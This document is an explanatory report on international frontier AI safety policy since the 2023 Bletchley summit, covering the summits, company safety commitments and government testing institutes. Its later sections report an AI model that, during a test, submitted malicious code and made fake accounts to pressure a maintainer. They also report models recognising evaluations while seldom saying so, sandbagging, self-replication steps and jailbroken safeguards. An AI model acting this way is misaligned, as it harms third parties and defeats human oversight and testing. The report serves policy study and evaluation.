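# International frontier AI safety since the 2023 Bletchley summit: how national rules diverged and how the gaps might be closed

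## The 2023 Bletchley summit and the ideas behind it

International work on frontier AI safety is governments' joint effort to manage the dangers of the most capable AI systems. It took formal shape at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group agreed a separate statement on testing new models. Neither text is legally binding, and their wording left the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom free to build the very different arrangements that they have since built on this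 common base.

### What "frontier AI" meant, and what people feared from it

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set the meeting's scope, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In autumn 2023 that mostly meant large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The UK Government's discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. It excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although the Declaration included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities.

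A definition like this changes whenever someone releases a better model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already complained in July 2023 of "an undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. The article traced the term to a white paper that OpenAI had published that month, so it came from the industry that governments were proposing to oversee.

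The agenda began with three dangers. Two were forms of misuse, in which an attacker uses a model to help make a biological weapon or to break into computer systems. The third was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it. Participants did not think the models of 2023 were very dangerous in any of these ways, so the case for acting rested on how the technology was developing. According to the discussion notes in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors. On loss of control, the notes report that existing systems needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans, but that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from later ones.

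### Training compute

Companies need to be able to tell whether a law applies to them, and "among the most advanced" is too vague for that. Several legislators have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which count the total performed rather than the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week.

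For a language model there is a simple estimate:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model processes in training. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

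The European Commission's published examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). That is far below the two best-known legal thresholds, 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the US executive order of October 2023. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 170 trillion.

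A count of training operations is linked to danger through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues found that when developers use compute efficiently, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts loss by about 11%, and lower loss tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler point out that compute is also practical for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins and the firm that rents out the chips can confirm it. They still call it a crude proxy, suitable for identifying models that deserve a closer look but not for deciding what safeguards those models need.

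The compute count misses some large gains in capability. According to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler, improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually adds only about 1% to the count. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is usually measured on the raw model after the first stage of training. It therefore does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

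Researchers and regulators disagree even about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count nearly all compute that adds to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data that the developer later discards. They exclude failed experiments and allow an error of 30% in either direction.

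### Testing, company policies and open models

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. Testers might check whether the model can guide a novice through a step in growing a pathogen, or whether a persistent user can get it to answer requests it initially refuses. Until 2023, developers did any such testing themselves. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) objected to companies "marking their own homework" and announced a government AI Safety Institute that would do some of the testing.

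A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Participants at Bletchley called this responsible capability scaling. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published safety policies a few days earlier, on 27 October. The roundtable on the subject concluded that such policies were only a baseline and that governments still needed to regulate.

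An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can then study and adapt it freely, but the release is irreversible. The developer cannot patch or switch off downloaded copies, as it could a model kept on its own servers. Chinese participants at Bletchley differed on open release. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, called for open-source access to AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable, questioned whether open release could continue for the largest models. The question has become more pressing because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities.

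Both Bletchley texts are non-binding. They record what the parties intend but, unlike a treaty or other binding agreement, create no legal duties. A party that abandons them may damage its reputation but does not break the law.

### What the Declaration's signatories took on

In the central passage of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agree that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and say that many of the risks are inherently international and so best addressed through cooperation.

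The Bletchley Declaration sets out a two-part agenda. Governments will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each will develop its own policies in response, with more openness from companies, better measures and tools for testing, and more expertise in government. The signatories also resolve to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. They assign developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but attach no obligation to it.

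Nearly every operative clause of the Bletchley Declaration lets countries avoid a firm commitment. Countries will "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government keeps to the Declaration whether it passes a statute with heavy fines or no law at all, so no country was in breach when national rules later diverged.

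The Bletchley Declaration sets no compute or capability threshold, so two governments can disagree about whether it covers a given model without either misreading it. It places no specific duty on any company and provides for no inspections or penalties. It also doesn't set up a secretariat, which left the follow-up to whichever country hosted the next summit (South Korea, then France).

Participants at the summit did raise stronger measures, which the UK Government listed in its chair's summary as matters for future sessions. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was to presume, at least in some circumstances, that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, with "gates" to pass before release. A further proposal was for governments to test models early in training as well as when they are finished.

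### The testing statement, and why China is not on it

The second day's text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is narrower and more practical. The EU took part, along with ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models, before and after deployment, for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and, when it was safe, share results with countries where a model would be used.

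Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. That description is generous, because although the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, no government gained a right of access or the power to delay a launch. The participants also did not settle what should happen when a model fails. The real change was in principle, as governments and companies now agreed that a developer should not be the sole judge of its model's safety.

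China accepted the Declaration but does not appear in the testing statement. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters on 2 November that Chinese representatives did not take part in the second day's talks. A day later, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had been present, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. When asked why China had not been invited to discuss testing, Sunak said that Britain engages with China where it can and also protects itself against risks. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not suit China.

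No official reason is on record from that week, and it is unclear whether China declined or was never asked. The content of the two texts suggests an explanation, though. A government can agree that AI could be catastrophic without revealing or giving up anything. Testing for national security risks reveals what a model can do for an attacker, and the statement describes working on it with governments that have "aligned interests". Neither London nor Beijing had much reason to want the other involved. As a result, the only Bletchley text about actual testing did not include China, one of the two leading AI powers.

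### Three governments already on their own paths

All three main jurisdictions had begun work on AI policy before the Bletchley summit. Britain had put £100 million into an expert taskforce, which it was about to turn into the AI Safety Institute, and had decided not to rush into legislation. President Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that required developers above the compute threshold to notify the US government and share their safety test results, and Vice President Harris announced an American safety institute on the summit's first day. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, a binding regulation. Martha Bennett of the research firm Forrester said in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* that the European and American measures, and a G7 code of conduct from the same week, all had "more substance than the Bletchley Declaration".

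### Too narrow, too weak?

The other common complaint was that the organisers had chosen the wrong risks. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy for the agenda. The government answered that other bodies, among them the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, were already working on these, and that a white paper covered them at home. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied, fairly, that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". The summit turned out to be somewhat broader than its scope paper. One roundtable dealt entirely with harms to society, and the Declaration mentions bias, privacy and deceptive content, although its agenda for action is about frontier AI.

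The Declaration's text supports the critics who called it weak. In the organisers' defence, Sunak argued that countries could not hope to work together until they had a shared understanding of the risks, which they lacked. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which was set up to establish a scientific consensus, and the summit commissioned a comparable report on AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank called the Declaration a statement of intent but saw value in China's participation, because it gave rivals a common language. That seems right, if incomplete. It is hard to imagine Washington and Beijing both signing a text that included inspections in November 2023, and getting both signatures required thin content.

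Sunak's other argument, that a state cannot write sensible laws for a technology it does not yet understand, is weaker. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in comments that the University of Oxford (2023) published before the summit, called this view of the science "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and what it does. The American order was also a counterexample, because a government can require companies to report test results before it understands frontier models, and the reports help it understand them.

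## How the summits and company promises work

The AI summits have no founding treaty and no permanent staff. Each host country picks the themes and the guests, diplomats negotiate a text in the weeks before, and governments endorse it at the meeting or soon after. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a late draft for the 2026 summit, still had a blank for the number of countries. Companies sometimes sign a text of their own. When the next host takes over, little obliges anyone to report on the previous promises.

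### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, but China signed neither text. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources collects both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

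The ministers were more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. They named two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, with proposals ready before the next summit. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. But no one had the job of collecting the proposals, and the Paris summit produced no shared thresholds.

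### Paris and New Delhi

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It invited about 90 countries, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, and put the safety work into a track called "Trust", one of five themes. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* lists the other four as public interest, the future of work, innovation and global governance.

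The closing declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI had 61 signatories, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

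India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian organisers shifted the emphasis again, to economic development and access. Bhavsar (2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*) reported that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Secure and trusted AI is one of the declaration's seven pillars, alongside aims such as wider access to AI resources, economic growth and training. The principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*), which helps to explain how governments that had split in Paris could all sign a year later.

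Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants the Geneva summit to focus on international law and commonly accepted rules, as BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported.

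### What the companies promised

The most concrete promises from any of the summits came from companies. On the first day in Seoul, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, have joined since.

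The voluntary commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit have eight clauses. The only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the summit in France. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the full text.

Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under clause II, it sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. The company chooses the thresholds itself, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government. It must explain its choice and give examples, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under clause III, the company explains how it will keep risks below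 the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft.

Clause IV contains the central commitment. The company sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and it continues developing or deploying the model only if the risk remaining after safeguards is below that threshold. "In the extreme", it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company adds filters to block such answers and tests again. If persistent users can still get the instructions, and nothing else the company tries brings the risk below the threshold, it has promised not to release the model.

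Clauses V and VI commit the company to keep improving these methods and to give named people the resources to carry them out. Clause VII commits it to publish how it is doing this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Clause VIII commits it to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and framework, so a company can comply by stating that it involves no outsiders.

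Each company picks its own thresholds, so clause IV is only as strict as the company makes it. xAI's framework sets its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both definitions are compatible with clause II, though their dollar figures differ at least a hundredfold. The commitments also do not specifically address models that a company uses only internally, a gap that the Forum post pointed out immediately.

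### Who kept the promises

The deadline was the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the original 16 companies and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports the tracker's count as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models.

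A published framework can still contain only weak commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

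These scores do not measure literal compliance with the Seoul text, whose commitments are much less demanding than a nuclear regulator's requirements would be. But some of the criteria closely match its clauses, and companies scored poorly on those. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the top score, 50%, for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. No company set a strong numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users can get around them.

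More is clearly possible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. (One caution about the ranking is that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.)

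The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed companies' practices as well as their written policies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All but DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed the Seoul commitments, but two of the signatories, Mistral and Zhipu, had still not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

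| Signatory | Has published a framework | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | none | D- |
| Mistral | No | none | F |

The institute is not a neutral grader. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the grading method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

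Neither study can show whether a company does what its framework says. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A company may also be more careful in private than its published policy suggests.

### How the pause promise weakened

The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of two frameworks that changed during 2025 and found that some wording had been weakened without a clear justification. In its February draft, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" show such experts fuller versions of its publications. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, a month after releasing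 Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. One of its thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The older version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the newer one refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released.

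Anthropic went further, but it explained why. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, from February 2026, drops the unilateral pause and separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its test results were no longer clear. The models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were out by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards for later models, such as security against the most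 capable state hackers.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with risk reports, published every three to six months and reviewed by outsiders in some circumstances. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument has some merit, because a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic signed clause IV, which has no exception for what competitors do. The company could answer that the Seoul text allows approaches to evolve, but on that reading a signatory can drop the central promise by writing a good explanation.

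According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pause pledges too. Standards tied to competitors' behaviour can keep falling, because when one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can do the same without adding much risk by comparison. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, on condition that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could check on each other. A summit ought to be a natural place to arrange such a pause, but the series has no mechanism for doing so.

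### Turning the series into an institution

The most developed plan for fixing this comes from the Oxford Martin School. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues set it out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (July 2026), which updates a memo from early 2025. They argue that the series has grown in scale and participation but still depends on informal structures, an agenda that each host sets and an improvised secretariat. They want two tracks of participation, so that a growing public event does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. They also call for a more durable secretariat, an agenda coordinated between hosts, and technical meetings to complement the summits.

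The secretariat is the easiest of these to defend. The ministers' thresholds disappeared between Seoul and Paris, and non-profits had to count which companies had kept their promises. A few permanent staff could keep a list of promises, ask each signatory once a year what it had done and publish the replies, without any government giving up power. The case for technical meetings is nearly as strong. If, as Anthropic found, a model can be out of date before a biological trial of it ends, leaders who meet once a year are poorly placed to decide what counts as a dangerous result.

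Defenders of the present arrangement can point to the growing number of signatories. The Seoul ministerial statement had 28 (including the EU), the Paris declaration had 61, and the New Delhi declaration had about 90. China rejoined the signatories in Paris and the United States did so in New Delhi, and it is doubtful that either would have signed a text with reporting duties. Before Paris, GovAI thought a wider summit might bring more international awareness and engagement. Smaller states also have reason to prefer a wider summit. In New Delhi, Parmelin urged them to organise so that a few major powers do not end up governing AI by themselves, and an inner track for countries with frontier developers could look to them like that outcome.

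Still, much of the growth in signatures came as the texts moved away from frontier safety, so the totals are a poor measure of cooperation on it. The series could add a second, technical track without becoming any narrower. Bletchley and Seoul both had one in practice, in the small group that agreed its own text. The difficulty is deciding who should belong to it. China was outside the small group both times, and of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, two never signed the Seoul commitments and the third has published no framework. A track without China would leave those companies out, but one with China would have to discuss dangerous capabilities among governments that did not even sign the same testing statement at Bletchley.

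## Government testing institutes and shared scientific reports

Between summits, public institutes that test models themselves do much of governments' technical work on frontier AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 models in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST. The counts are not comparable because one model can go through several evaluations. Neither institute can stop a launch or make a company hand over a model.

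### From access agreement to published result

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The American institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover joint research and evaluation before and after release, and allow testing in classified settings. Signing is voluntary, and Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

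The company then gives the testers access, and the kind of access limits what they can learn. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or is declining to use it, so developers often give CAISI versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testers may also want the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for AISI by having them play research assistants inside an AI company and watching for attempts to sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for three Claude models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had to rely more on GPT-5's actions to judge it.

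Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the deepest kind of access, which is to a model's internal activity, because without it governments may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in more access, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

The simplest capability tests are question sets and hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. For harder skills, AISI gives the model tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated company network (a "cyber range"). It also runs uplift studies, which compare people using AI with people using only other resources. AISI repeats most tasks ten times per model, because a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

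Test results depend heavily on how much time the testers have. In one experiment, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model, without changing the model itself, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A test that finishes before anyone has done this work gives a lower bound on what the model can do, because a determined attacker can spend more than two weeks on the same improvements.

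In AISI's safeguard tests, experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI records how many hours they take to find one. They have succeeded against every system they have tested.

The institutes first report privately to the developer. The UK government (2025) says that AISI helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are in wide use. In the United States, officials from several agencies may take part in the tests and send feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. The institutes publish results last, if at all. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had shared its results mainly inside government and with companies until December 2025. Even then, it chose not to compare named models or developers. Readers can learn that experts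 broke one leading system in ten minutes, but not which company developed it. Withholding names probably helps keep companies willing to take part, but it also protects careless developers.

### Two years of results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. It shows large gains in every area AISI tested, including chemistry and biology.

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
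|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level (under a year's experience) | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a human at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication, such as buying computing power | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, for two models |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a different system released six months later |

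AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling at least every eight months. The self-replication figure is the easiest to misread because it comes from 11 separate tasks, all simpler than their real equivalents, whereas a model would have to chain such steps together undetected to spread. Models did worst at the later steps, such as keeping access to a computer after copying themselves onto it.

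The safeguard result is good news for only some systems. In one comparison of models, differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that safeguards are strong where companies have put effort into them, but basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems.

The cyber ranges show how quickly a test can become too easy. In the December 2025 results, which covered the first three stages of a nine-stage range, models were improving at the easiest stage but still rarely completed the other two. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2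 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's network intrusion test in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results show that the two Astra models can find their own way into a fairly well-secured network. They do not show that a member of the public could do this with ChatGPT, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Since both Astra models passed in every completed run, AISI can now use the test to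 compare them only on speed and cost.

This was close to what Sunak had asked for in 2023, since a government body checked a company's assessment of its own model. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI reported that its test supported that rating. But the arrangement had limits, because the public had the model for about two weeks before AISI published its findings. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and AISI published on 1 December.

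### When the model knows, and when the test leaks

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who rely on the model's disclosures would miss most cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a more recent test, in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The 80% and 96% figures measure different things and don't show a trend, but a clean result on either model is hard to interpret.

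A model can recognise a test without cheating in it. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform when instructed to ("sandbagging"), but by December 2025 it had not detected any model doing so unprompted. This is only partly reassuring. In AISI's own trials on a larger model, its detection methods became less accurate on long, complicated tasks, partly because they did not reliably distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

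If a test cannot settle how a model will behave, someone has to monitor the model in use. Companies now commonly have a second model read an agent's actions and chain of thought, and block anything harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that make such monitoring work. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned about the problem in May. This makes monitoring, the most natural fallback for an institute that no longer trusts its tests, less reliable.

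AISI has also had a test go wrong. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model had internet access because a real attacker would. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026), which identified the incident in July, says no real-world harm resulted.

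AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how it designs them. These measures seem clearly right, but a sealed environment is less like the world an attacker works in, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise as a test.

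### AISI and CAISI compared

The two institutes started with very different budgets. Congress allotted the American one up to $10 million for 2024, while AISI's forerunner had £100 million in funding. The British government says AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI as "tiny".

Both changed their names in 2025. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said that the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its work changed less than the new name suggests. AISI still studies loss of control, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a section on society, with findings on political persuasion and the use of AI for emotional support.

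The American change, in June, went further. The new name dropped the word "safety", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and best practice. CAISI concentrates on national security, and its agreements with companies are also meant to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". An office that companies see as an ally in Washington may get better access than a regulator would, but it also has more reason to avoid embarrassing them.

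CAISI has been unsettled since. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News reported that by November the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Its name may also have changed again, since FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spells it "CAISSI". An executive order of June 2026 set up a separate voluntary scheme for early access under other agencies, and it is unclear whether CAISI's tests will feed into it.

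A statute would help with some of this. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AISI has no statute either, and sits inside a government department. For now its advantage over CAISI is its money, staff and regular publishing, all of which a later government could cut.

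### The international network

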